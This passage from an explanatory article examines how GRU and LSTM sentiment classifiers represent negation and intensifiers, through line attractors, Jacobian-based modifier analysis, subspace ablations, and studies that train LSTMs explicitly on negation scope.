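This GRU also had a line attractor. Valence words moved the state along the line, but "not" and "extremely" pushed it off the line, to places where the network responded differently to the next word. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", which matched the rules of the language.

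Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then looked at how the state returned to the line. Near a fixed point, changes in the hidden state can be separated into modes, each of which fades or oscillates at its own rate. "Extremely" pushed the state mostly along a mode that fades almost immediately, while "not" pushed it along a pair of oscillating modes. An oscillation seems well suited to a rule that applies fully for four words and then stops, because with plain fading the negation would weaken with each word.

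Removing the fast mode's part of the state after "extremely" eliminated the word's effect on "bad". Removing the oscillating pair also eliminated the effect of "not" in "not the the the bad". The GRU needed these modes to apply the modifiers.

However, the operator account is built into the toy language. Its negator always reverses signs, each valence word often follows the negator, and the network is trained on the correct score after every word. With real reviews, none of these conditions is guaranteed. The experiment still shows how a GRU can implement a negation operator, and what to look for in a network trained on real text.

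### Searching 10,000 words for modifiers

In the toy network, a modifier moved the state to a place where the next word had a different effect. For their main analysis, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for the same property in their most accurate network, a GRU trained on Yelp, without deciding in advance which words were modifiers.

They measured it with the input Jacobian, J, the matrix of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the next word. J has one column for each word in the vocabulary, and the column for "good" approximates how "good" would change the hidden state if it came next. J depends on the network's state when it reads the word.

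For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started at a point h* on the line attractor, fed in the word, and compared J before and after:

```
h_mod = F(h*, word)              state after reading the word
ΔJ    = J(h_mod) − J(h*)         change in the response to the next word
size  = √(sum of the squares of all entries of ΔJ)
```

Most words changed the Jacobian very little, but a minority changed it a lot. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo counted a word as a modifier if it changed the Jacobian by more than 0.1. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary, but report that their results don't depend much on it.

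The search found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", although nobody had given the network a list of negators or intensifiers. It also found "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The measure shows how much a word changes the network's response to later words, but not whether the change is related to negation.

### What the barcodes show

To see the direction of the change, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed what they call a barcode for each modifier. A barcode has one value for each following word x:

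```
barcode(x) = wᵀ ΔJ x
```

Here x is a vector that selects the word's column, and w contains the output layer's weights. The value is an estimate of how much the modifier changes the word's immediate effect on the logit. If "good" normally adds 1.0 but adds −0.4 after "not", the barcode of "not" has a value of −1.4 for "good". (These numbers are invented.)

They calculated barcodes for 200 words, the 100 most positive and the 100 most negative in a separate bag-of-words classifier:

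| Preceding word | Change for positive words | Change for negative words |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| "extremely" | More positive | More negative |
| "not" | More negative | More positive |

The negative-word account cannot explain the barcode of "not". If "not" only lowered the score by a fixed amount when the network read it, the next word would have its usual effect, and all 200 barcode values would be zero. The barcode leaves out any direct push that "not" gives along the line, so "not" could still be both a modifier and a mildly negative word in this network.

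The signs of the values do not establish that "not" reverses sentiment, because a modifier that only weakened the next word would produce the same signs. The following example, again with invented numbers, compares the two:

| | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effect | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Barcode of a word that weakens | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Resulting effect | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Barcode of a word that reverses | −1.4 | 1.4 |
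| Resulting effect | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Distinguishing weakening from reversal requires comparing each barcode value with the word's usual effect, because weakening alone would raise "not bad" above "bad". It could even make "not good" slightly negative if "not" is itself a mildly negative word.

The LSTM that Arras and colleagues tested on SST labelled nearly all negated negative phrases, such as "not bad", as negative. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the change that "not" makes to negative words in their GRU as strongly positive. These results are compatible because a word can become much less negative without changing its phrase's label. The GRU also had far more training data, probably with many more examples of "not bad".

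Barcodes are also approximate, because they use derivatives to predict the effect of a whole word. In the toy network, such predictions were about 92% of the actual change in the output.

### Negators and intensifiers share two directions

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the hidden states that followed all the modifier words and looked for the directions in which these states varied most. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation. They call the space spanned by such directions the modifier subspace, and chose it to be at right angles to the line attractor so that it would exclude ordinary positive or negative valence.

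Negators such as "not" and "never" lie on one side of this plane, and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" lie on the other. The network therefore handles negation through a more general mechanism for modifying the words that follow, rather than representing it separately.

The GRU's starting state also lies in the intensifying part of the plane, which gives extra weight to the first words of a review. This could affect tests on short phrases. When "not bad" is the entire text, the network reads "not" from that state, whereas in the middle of a review its state would usually be closer to the line.

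If negators and intensifiers push in opposite directions, they might interfere with each other. In "not very good", "very" could cancel part of the push from "not", even though the phrase is clearly negative. Each barcode covers a single modifier, so they do not show whether this happens.

The small number of directions is evidence against a simple list of stored pairs. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that they could approximate the input Jacobian after any modifier with a short sum:

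```
J(h_mod) ≈ J(h*) + s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + s₃A₃
```

The matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the same for every modifier. Only the numbers s₁, s₂ and s₃ differ, and they depend on how far the modifier pushes the state in each of three directions. One term captured 83% of the variation in the Jacobian across modifiers, two captured 96% and three captured 98%.

Three numbers describe almost everything that "not" does to the words after it, and another three describe "never". If the network instead stored a list of pairs, it could treat "not dull" and "never dull" in unrelated ways. Because "very" and "not" act through the same matrices, the network might correctly negate a word that often followed "very" in training but never followed "not". The operator account predicts this kind of generalisation.

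However, the mechanism is less general for some words. "Stars" responds strongly to one of the two main directions but hardly at all to the other. "Zero" and "five" push the state only in the first direction, which presumably helps the network process "zero stars" and "five stars". So the network has also learned something specific to particular word combinations, though it uses the same subspace for them as for "not".

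### Does an LSTM do the same?

The 96.2% figure and the Jacobian analysis apply to one GRU. In a supplement, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the main steps for an LSTM trained on the same reviews. They plotted the change in the input Jacobian, the path of the hidden state after a modifier, the arrangement of modifiers in the subspace, and the barcodes of "the", "extremely" and "not". They describe the results as very similar to the GRU's.

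This is good evidence that the LSTM also handles modifiers by moving its state off the line. But the supplement shows the LSTM results only as plots, so we can't tell exactly how many directions the LSTM uses or how quickly the effect of "not" fades.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also compared the networks' outputs for "awesome" and "awful" alone, after "extremely" and after "not". The LSTM, the GRU and another gated network adjusted their outputs in similar ways. A plain recurrent network without gates hardly adjusted its outputs and had no clear modifier subspace. Plain networks could in theory implement the same mechanism, so the researchers suspect that they are harder to train.

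### How long the effect of "not" lasts

To measure how long a modifier's effect lasts, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed the Yelp GRU a modifier followed by padding, which is filler with no content. The state jumped off the line and returned over about five to ten steps. The two main directions had similar barcodes but faded at different rates, with average time constants τ of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. (A token is a word or punctuation mark.) For exponential fading, the share that remains after k tokens is:

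```
share remaining = e^(−k/τ)
```

| Tokens between "not" and the affected word | Faster direction (τ = 2.6) | Slower direction (τ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 2 | 46% | 63% |
| 4 | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

The effect of "not" is therefore strongest on the next word and small after ten tokens. The two time constants are averages, so the figures for particular modifiers vary.

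Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say in one place that the effect lasts for "tens of tokens" and in another that it lasts for a few words. Their decay times support the shorter estimate, because less than 1% of the effect would remain in either direction after 20 tokens.

They also cite human judgments of scope, including those in Strohm and Klinger's (2018) study of tweets, *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*. Strohm and Klinger compared three ways of deciding whether a negator applies to an emotion word such as "love". The simplest method worked best. It counts the next two words as negated, or fewer if punctuation or a word like "but" comes first. It was correct for 93.6% of the emotion words it marked as negated, and it found 87.9% of those that a human annotator had marked.

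A network whose negation fades after a few words could therefore handle many ordinary cases. In the sentences Barnes and colleagues studied, the negator and the sentiment word were also only about two and a half words apart on average. But Strohm and Klinger's rule stops at punctuation and at "but", while simple fading does not.

### Distance is not grammatical scope

*Detecting negation scope is easy, except when it isn't* (Fancellu, Lopez and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reviewer who does "not" use a certain modem "since I have cable access". The scope of "not" ends before "since", no matter how close the following words are to "not".

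Two sentences show why distance is not enough:

- "I do not plan to make you suffer."
- "It was not cheap but it was excellent."

*Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis* (2016) uses the first sentence to show that the scope of negation can extend beyond nearby words. In both sentences, four words separate "not" from the sentiment word, so 21% and 39% of the push would remain in the GRU's two main directions. A mechanism that depended only on distance would therefore treat "suffer" and "excellent" alike, even though "not" applies only to "suffer".

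Longer sentences make the difference larger. In "I would not describe any of the dishes that we ordered here as good", ten words separate "not" from "good", so little of the effect would be left. The mechanism can also fail because of word order. In "Good is not the word I would use", the network has already added the effect of "good" when it reaches "not", and a modifier changes only the network's response to later words.

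The GRU may do better than this by using words that mark the end of a scope. "But" or a full stop could return the state to the line before the effect of "not" would have faded on its own. The decay times do not rule this out, because Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured them with padding. A better test would compare how much of the effect remains after "not cheap but it was" and after "not plan to make you".

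Fancellu and colleagues found that in a collection of product reviews, punctuation marked the boundaries of 80% of the annotated negation scopes. When they trained a bidirectional LSTM to find scopes in these reviews, it got 92% of such cases exactly right but only 23% of the others. So even an LSTM trained on scope can rely heavily on a simple cue. The 80% partly reflects the annotation rules, however. Under stricter rules, which also include the subject of the sentence in the scope, the share was 42% in a sample of 100 sentences.

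Recurrent networks can learn something closer to grammatical scope if their task requires it. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained GRUs on arithmetic such as "(8 − ((5 − 7) − 2))", where a minus sign in front of a bracket affects everything inside it, however long the bracket is. A simple classifier could predict from the best GRU's hidden state whether the next number should be added or subtracted. It was at least 98% accurate for expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate for those with nine.

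For ordinary language, the evidence is mixed. *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (Jumelet and Hupkes, 2018) studied an LSTM that predicts the next word. A linear classifier used the LSTM's hidden states to label each word as before, inside or after the scope of a negator, as the negator itself, or as a form of "any". It was 89.7% accurate, compared with 72.5% when it used sums of ordinary word vectors instead. The LSTM also correctly preferred "any" to "some" after a negator, but this preference weakened with distance.

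Other experiments suggest that such networks often respond to a recent negator whether or not it is grammatically relevant. "Ever" normally needs a negator that applies to it, so "The man who did not call has ever been late" is ungrammatical. But *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) reports that earlier studies found an irrelevant negator made words like "ever" at least as predictable for LSTMs as a relevant one did.

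A network could also link a negator to the next word of a certain type. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) tested sentence vectors from several recurrent networks. Each sentence had two verbs and one negator, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", and a classifier had to decide from the vector whether a given verb was negated. It was 99.0% accurate with vectors from an LSTM and 96.6% with vectors from a GRU, compared with 50.9% for averaged word vectors. Adverbs often separated the negator from its verb, so adjacency alone was not enough to match them. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the networks linked the negator to the next verb, which works for these sentences but is not the same as identifying grammatical scope.

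None of these networks were trained on sentiment labels. A single negation seldom decides the label of a Yelp review, so a Yelp classifier benefits less from learning exactly where a negation ends. An effect that covers the next few words may be good enough.

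## Is that change necessary, and how much accuracy does it explain?

A network can contain a pattern without relying on it, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier subspace from their GRU and measured the loss in accuracy. They also added decaying modifier effects to a bag-of-words model and measured the gain. The results on Yelp suggest that modifiers explain most of the GRU's advantage over a plain bag-of-words model, but don't separate negation from other kinds of modification.

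### What shuffling destroys

Shuffling the words of each Yelp test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points. The LSTM and a third gated network lost similar amounts, while the plain recurrent network lost almost no accuracy.

The 4-point drop in accuracy leaves the GRU below a bag-of-words model, which never uses word order. On ordinary reviews, the GRU scores 95.84% and the bag-of-words model 93.57%, a gap of 2.27 points. The GRU probably still applies its modifiers to whatever words now follow them. If "not" lands in front of "delicious" in a favourable review, the network would count "delicious" wrongly.

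Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, avoided this problem by shuffling the training reviews instead. Their LSTM scored 95.11% on Yelp after ordinary training and 93.49% after training on shuffled text, with the test reviews in their normal order both times. The 1.62-point loss is a better estimate of how much word order adds to an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp, because a network trained on shuffled text learns no reliable modifiers that it could misapply.

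This smaller figure still covers more than negation, because shuffling also breaks up other phrases and mixes the clauses of a sentence. *Out of Order* (2020) describes a gentler test that shuffles chunks of two or three words as well as single words. With chunks of three, two out of three pairs of neighbouring words stay together, so "not bad" would often survive. Comparing the versions on Yelp would show how much of the loss comes from breaking up short phrases, but not how much comes from negation.

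### Removing the modifier subspace

For the removal experiment, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used a subspace of three directions and projected the GRU's state out of it after every word. If the columns of a matrix M are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, the operation is:

```
h_t  ←  h_t − M Mᵀ h_t
```

Mᵀh_t gives the state's position along each of the three directions, and the subtraction sets all three positions to zero. The subspace is perpendicular to the line attractor, so the subtraction should not change the running sentiment score.

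The first test used three short reviews: "This movie is awesome. I like it.", a version with "not" and "don't", and a version with "extremely" and "definitely". The intact GRU gave them clearly different scores. After the removal, the scores followed nearly the same path, so the network still counted "awesome" and "like" but no longer adjusted them for the modifiers. Removing three random directions instead had no visible effect.

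The results were similar across the whole test set. Removing the modifier subspace reduced accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the GRU needs the subspace to process modifiers. There is less published evidence for negation in particular, since the only negated phrases in the three reviews are "not awesome" and "don't like it". Both negate something positive, and a negated negative would be a better test.

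The random control is also rather easy to pass. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo number the GRU's modes up to at least 194, so it has at least that many units. With 194 units, three random directions contain on average about 1.5% of the variation in the state, so removing them hardly changes it. A stricter control would remove three other directions that account for as much of the variation as the modifier subspace does.

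*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) shows why the control matters. The researchers removed 738 directions in BERT's states that carried grammatical information, and the model's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop would have occurred without targeting grammatical information.

A component's normal value on the line attractor need not be zero, so setting it to zero may put the GRU in a state that it never normally reaches. Replacing the component with its usual value on the line would be less likely to do this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing a set of neurons gave completely different results from replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

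Some of the lost accuracy is also unrelated to modifier words. Removing two modifier directions from only the GRU's starting state, which emphasises the first words of a review, lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 test reviews, while removing two random directions caused no loss.

### Why the plain network hardly responds to "not"

Unlike the gated networks, the plain recurrent network hardly adjusts its scores for "awesome" and "awful" after "not", and on Yelp it was less accurate than a bag of words, at 92.96%. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that the cause is difficulty in training, not a lack of capacity. The equation of a plain network shows that it could do the computation:

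```
h_t = tanh( V h_{t−1} + W x_t + b )
```

A plain network only adds the word to the earlier state, with no gate to multiply one by the other. But the slope of tanh depends on that sum, so "not" can change how strongly each unit responds to the next word. Suppose "bad" raises the score by 1 through one unit and lowers it by 2 through another, for a net effect of −1. If "not" pushes the second unit to a flatter part of tanh, where it responds a quarter as strongly, the net effect of "bad" becomes 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. A plain network can therefore reverse a word's effect, although training has to find a suitable arrangement of units.

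*Modeling Compositionality with Multiplicative Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) suggested that negation might be easier to model with explicit multiplication. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) compared plain and gated networks after extensive tuning. Plain networks could store slightly more information per parameter but were much harder to train, and the lack of multiplication between units did not appear to limit them. This supports the training explanation only indirectly, because the evidence comes from tasks such as memorising random labels.

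The third gated network, the Update Gate RNN, has only one gate, which controls how much of the old state the network keeps. It responded to "not" much as the LSTM did and scored 95.67% on Yelp, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM. This kind of processing therefore does not require an LSTM's separate memory or three gates.

### From the Jacobian to a word count with modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's approximation of the input Jacobian, which captures 98% of the variation across modifiers with three terms, also leads to a simple classifier. They call the approximation a bilinear model, because each term multiplies a number that depends on the state by one that depends on the next word. The first of these numbers, s_p, is how far the modifier has pushed the state from the line attractor in a direction m_p of the modifier subspace:

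```
s_p = m_p · (h_mod − h*)
```

To find a word's immediate effect on the sentiment score, we multiply the approximate Jacobian, with its fixed matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃, by the output weights w:

```
effect of word x ≈ wᵀJ(h*)x + s₁wᵀA₁x + s₂wᵀA₂x + s₃wᵀA₃x
```

The first term is one fixed number per word, like a weight in a bag-of-words model. Each of the other terms is another fixed number per word, which contributes only while s_p is away from zero. After a modifier, s_p shrinks toward zero within a few words as the state returns to the line.

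This suggests a simple extension of the bag-of-words model. Each word gets an ordinary weight β and an extra weight β_mod, and recent modifiers determine how much the extra weight counts:

```
score = b + Σ_t [ β(x_t) + m_t β_mod(x_t) ]
m_t   = Σ_j α_j e^(−k_j/τ_j)
```

The second sum covers the modifiers that came before word x_t. Modifier j has a strength α_j and a time constant τ_j, and k_j is its distance from x_t in words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used 400 modifiers and learned all the weights from the reviews. They describe three sets of extra weights, but their formula multiplies all three by the same m_t, so they add up to the single set β_mod shown here.

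Take "not a bad film", and suppose "not" has a strength of −1 and a time constant of 4 words. The weights are invented:

| Word | β | m_t | β_mod | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| "a" | 0 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | −1.5 | −0.61 | −2.5 | 0.02 |
| "film" | 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −0.18, while an ordinary bag of words with the same β weights would give −1.7. Without the "a" in between, the modifier would affect "bad" more strongly, and "not bad" would score +0.25. An intensifier such as "very" would have a positive strength, so it would make "bad" more negative.

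### How much accuracy the modifiers recover

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained several versions of this model. In the simplest version with modifiers, β_mod equals β, so a modifier rescales the ordinary weight of every word by the same factor. Other versions also treat the start and end of a review as modifiers, because the GRU gives extra weight to words in both places.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
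|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end, ordinary weights | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| With start and end, extra weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers, ordinary weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, extra weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, start and end, extra weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Plain recurrent network | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| Update Gate RNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
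| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the fullest model gains 2.06 points over the bag of words, which is 91% of the GRU's advantage of 2.27. Modifiers alone gain 1.83 points, or 81%. The start and end terms add 0.80 points to a plain bag of words but only 0.23 once the modifiers are included. The two kinds of context therefore overlap, and the share that each explains depends on which we add first.

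Adding modifiers with ordinary weights is the step most relevant to the operator account. It takes only two numbers per modifier, 800 in all, and raises accuracy by 1.19 points, about half of the GRU's advantage. Each modifier then applies the same rule to every word, including words it never preceded in training. Such a general rule evidently improves accuracy on Yelp, so training can favor learning one.

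The 91% figure does not apply to the LSTM. On Yelp, the LSTM scores 0.58 points lower than the fullest word-count model, so it has no remaining advantage to explain. On IMDB, the LSTM scores 2.12 points higher than a bag of words, and the fullest word-count model accounts for only 1.28 of those points (60%). The GRU scores just 0.16 points higher than a bag of words on IMDB, and the fullest word-count model easily beats it.

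The IMDB comparison is also sensitive to training. In the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the LSTM scored 86.93% on IMDB, 1.60 points below a bag of words, whereas in another study by the same group it scored 2.12 points above. This 3.72-point difference between studies is larger than any of the effects the models are meant to explain.

### Similar accuracy from different computations

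A classifier that stores word pairs can recover as much accuracy as one with modifiers. In *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier that averages word vectors. It scored 93.8% on Yelp with single words and 95.7% with pairs of adjacent words added. The phrase-list classifier of Zhang and colleagues scored 95.64%, almost the same as the fullest word-count model. A model by Shen and colleagues reached 95.81% by averaging word vectors within short windows and keeping the largest value of each entry across windows.

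None of these three models has anything like a decaying modifier, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which computation the GRU uses. More generally, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different algorithms could match the internal computation of one network perfectly. Models with similar total accuracy can also make errors on different reviews. The GRU and the fullest word-count model make errors on 4.16% and 4.37% of reviews, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0.21% to 8.53% of reviews. Comparing their answers review by review would be more informative.

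The word-count model is still a better candidate than a list of pairs, because its form comes from measurements inside the GRU, and the removal experiment confirms that the GRU uses the subspace. The figures can't show how much of the accuracy comes from negation, because the 400 modifiers include intensifiers and the GRU's modifiers include words like "zero" and "worst". One test that needs little compute would be to retrain the word-count model with only the negators, and again with everything except the negators.

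### An experiment on negation alone

Removing the whole subspace can't isolate negation in the GRU, since negators and intensifiers use the same directions. A better experiment would leave the subspace in place and change only what "not" puts there. Take two texts that differ in one word, such as "the soup was not bad" and "the soup was also bad", and run the network on both up to that word. Then replace the modifier component of the first state with that of the second:

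```
h_swapped = h_not − M Mᵀ h_not + M Mᵀ h_also
```

The network then reads "bad" from the swapped state. The reverse swap puts the component from "not" into the text with "also". The three accounts predict different results:

| Account | "Not" component removed | "Not" component added |
|---|---|---|
| Negative word | "Bad" has the same effect as before | "Bad" has the same effect as before |
| Stored pairs | Familiar pairs lose their special effect | Only words from familiar pairs change |
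| Negation operator | "Bad" regains its usual effect | Negative words in general become less negative |

To distinguish between the last two accounts, the test should include sentiment words that never followed a negator in training. It should also include positive words and, for comparison, phrases with "very".

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar swap in language models. When the swap introduced the opposite polarity, Phi-4 Mini Instruct gave the answer that fitted the new polarity in 86.9% of cases and the original answer in 10.7%. When the swap kept the original polarity, accuracy stayed about normal, which shows that the swap itself did little damage. For the GRU, the equivalent control would be to swap in the component from another text that contains "not".

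The subspace might also carry other information, which *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) cautions is possible in this kind of experiment generally. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by restoring the information they had removed. Removing detailed parts of speech from BERT reduced its accuracy at predicting words to 12.3%, but supplying the correct parts of speech and retraining the last step brought it back to 92.7%. For negation, a researcher could remove the subspace and then give the GRU information about which words are negated. The accuracy regained would estimate how much negation contributes.

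Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report the removal only for the GRU, so the same tests on an LSTM would be new. An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, the hidden state and the cell state, and the swap would have to change both. If it changed only the hidden state, the trace of "not" in the cell state could affect the hidden state again at the next word.

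## Do LSTMs improve when they are taught about negation explicitly?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tried several ways of training LSTMs explicitly on negation, and accuracy usually rose, typically by about one percentage point. This suggests that LSTMs trained on ordinary sentiment labels had learned negation incompletely, since a network that already had a complete negation operator should hardly improve.

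The inference is imperfect. Any additional training goal can act as regularisation, keeping a network from fitting accidental details of its training data, so accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to negation. Explicit training may also make up for scarce data. SST has fewer than 2,000 sentences with a negator, so an LSTM that learns negation badly from SST might learn it well from a larger collection. A lack of improvement would be ambiguous too, because the explicit training might be badly designed. It therefore helps to know which sentences account for any improvement.

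### A penalty for inconsistent negation

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification*, made an LSTM predict sentiment at every word and added a penalty to the training loss when the prediction changed in an unexpected way. For a negator m, the penalty is:

```
q_prev  = softmax( T_m p_prev )
q_next  = softmax( T_m p_next )
penalty = min{ max(0, D(p, q_prev) − M),  max(0, D(p, q_next) − M) }
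```

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the network predicts at the negator, and p_prev and p_next are the predictions at the neighbouring positions. T_m is a matrix that training learns separately for each negator. D measures how far apart two predictions are, and M is a margin within which differences cost nothing. (As printed, their formula for D can never exceed zero, which would make the penalty zero everywhere. They presumably meant the standard symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

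Qian and colleagues' one-directional LSTM reads from right to left. In "It's not an interesting movie", it has already processed "an interesting movie" when it reaches "not", so the penalty ties the sentiment of "not an interesting movie" to that of "an interesting movie". The bidirectional version compares the negator's prediction with those of both neighbours, each from a different reading direction, and counts only the smaller difference. For simplicity, they leave out the scope of negation. In "It was not cheap but it was excellent", a network reading from the right has also processed "excellent", which "not" doesn't negate, by the time it reaches "not".

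With two classes, the matrix comes down to two numbers. If x is the probability of "positive" without the negator and y the probability with it, then:

```
y = σ( u (1 − x) + v x )
```

The number u sets the negated score of a completely negative phrase (x = 0), and v sets that of a completely positive one (x = 1). With invented values of u = 0.5 and v = −2, negation raises the negative phrase's score only to 0.62 but lowers the positive phrase's to 0.12. The rule can therefore make "not good" clearly negative and "not bad" only mildly positive, which is roughly how people read them.

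The penalty builds in the operator account because the same two numbers apply to every word after a given negator. However, the matrices aren't used in the final prediction, so the LSTM has to reproduce their effect with its own gates. The penalty also doesn't determine which effect is correct, because training adjusts T_m along with the network. If the network made every negated phrase more negative, T_m could adapt to that. The penalty mainly rewards consistency, and the direction of the effect has to come from the sentence labels and the matrix's starting values.

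### Where the gains came from

Qian and colleagues tested the method on SST with five classes and on Movie Review (MR), a set of 10,662 sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained only on sentence labels, but also added similar penalties for sentiment words, intensifiers and neutral words. The penalty for sentiment words relies on a lexicon that includes SST's own word labels, so the complete model had information that the plain LSTM lacked. The fairest comparison for negation is with a model that has every penalty except the one for negators:

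| Bidirectional LSTM | MR, all sentences | MR, with negator | SST, all sentences | SST, with negator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.3% | 72.0% | 46.5% | 39.8% |
| All penalties except negation | 81.2% | 74.2% | 47.6% | 41.6% |
| All penalties | 82.1% | 78.5% | 48.6% | 44.4% |

On MR, the plain LSTM was 7.3 points less accurate on sentences with negators than on the whole test set. The other penalties left this gap almost unchanged, at 7.0 points, but the negation penalty reduced it to 3.6. On SST, the gap was 6.7 points for the plain LSTM, 6.0 with the other penalties and 4.2 with the negation penalty. General regularisation alone probably would not help sentences with negators so much more than others, so these results are good evidence that the plain LSTM had not learned all it could about negation.

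Some of the gain looks like general regularisation, though. The negation penalty raised overall SST accuracy by 1.0 points, but only about 14% of the test sentences contain a negator, so the 2.8-point gain on those sentences accounts for only 0.4 points. The other 0.6 points must come from sentences without negators, or from chance differences between training runs.

Differences this small could be due to chance, and Qian and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) re-examined another method, which trains sentiment networks with explicit logic rules. When they averaged results over many more random starting points than was usual, they found that the rules were ineffective.

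The SST results also support the scarce-data explanation. A plain bidirectional LSTM trained on SST's phrase labels reached 49.1%, slightly more than the 48.6% reached with all the penalties but no phrase labels. More labels could therefore improve overall accuracy about as much as explicit rules.

Qian and colleagues also compared predictions for MR phrases with and without a negator. No very positive or very negative phrase kept that label after negation. "Not interesting" became negative, "not too bad" moved to neutral, and "not at home" remained neutral. These predictions are much closer to human ratings than the labels from Arras and colleagues' LSTM. But Qian and colleagues don't report this comparison for their plain LSTM, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour the penalty produced.

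### Training on sentiment and scope together

Another approach is to train the network on examples in which people have marked the negators and their scopes. In *Improving sentiment analysis with multi-task learning of negation*, Barnes, Velldal and Øvrelid (2020) used a network with two bidirectional LSTM layers. The lower layer learns to mark negators and the words in their scope. The upper layer predicts sentiment from the lower layer's hidden states and the original word embeddings. Training alternates between the two tasks, so both shape the lower layer.

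The negation examples came either from product reviews or from Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories. For comparison, Barnes and colleagues trained the same network on sentiment alone. These are averages over five runs:

| Sentiment test | Sentiment only | With negation in reviews | With negation in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 84.57% | 86.04% | 85.43% |
| SST, five classes | 46.49% | 46.75% | 47.33% |
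| Tweets, two classes | 84.0% | 84.02% | 83.53% |
| Tweets, three classes | 67.26% | 67.03% | 67.75% |

Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons, and four of the gains were statistically significant. To see whether negation was responsible, Barnes and colleagues split the SST test sentences by whether they contained a negator. With two classes, joint training raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the 319 sentences with a negator and by 1.3 points on the 1,502 without one, or about 7 and 20 more correct sentences respectively. With five classes, accuracy on sentences with negators fell by 0.4 points.

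Other results also make it doubtful that better knowledge of scope caused the gains:

- Joint training already improved the network with only ten negation examples, which is hardly enough to learn scope.
- Training the lower layer on negation first and on sentiment afterwards helped less than joint training, although training on negation alone produced a much better scope detector.
- A network that received a mark on every word from a negator to the next punctuation did worse than the sentiment-only network.

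General regularisation doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because training on parts of speech or on broad categories of meaning lowered accuracy on five-class SST. Training to recognise fixed expressions such as "by the way" raised it, but less than negation did. A separate study, *Lexicon information in neural sentiment analysis* (Barnes, Touileb and colleagues, 2019), improved a bidirectional LSTM by also training it on sentiment lexicons. Information relevant to sentiment therefore seems to help, whether or not it concerns negation.

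Joint training helped only once the network had about 5,000 sentences labelled for sentiment. With fewer, it made no difference or did harm. SST's phrase labels improved accuracy more than the negation examples did, though adding negation examples to the phrase labels improved it slightly further.

Sharing a network between tasks does not by itself fix the harder cases of negation. *Recurrent Neural Network for Text Classification with Multi-Task Learning* (2016) describes a recurrent network trained on several classification tasks, none of which taught negation scope. The network still misclassified "it never fails to engage us", as the LSTM of Arras and colleagues later did.

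### Can an LSTM learn scope at all?

An ordinary sentiment LSTM might handle negation scope badly because LSTMs cannot represent it, or because sentiment labels provide too little signal for learning it. Training an LSTM directly on scope tests the first possibility. *Neural Networks For Negation Scope Detection* (Fancellu, Lopez and Webber, 2016) trained a bidirectional LSTM on 848 sentences from the Sherlock Holmes stories. The input marked the negator, and the network classified every other word as inside or outside its scope.

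The best version found 85.1% of the words in the scopes, and 92.6% of the words it marked were correct. It got 63.9% of the scopes exactly right, about as many as an earlier system that used hand-written rules and a semantic parser (65.5%). The network did worse with longer scopes and sometimes continued a scope into the next clause. In "you don't know Sarah's temper or you would wonder no more", for example, it included the words after "or". It got 82.7% of the scopes exactly right on short, simple sentences from Wikipedia, but only 42.1% on more varied sentences with one-word negators.

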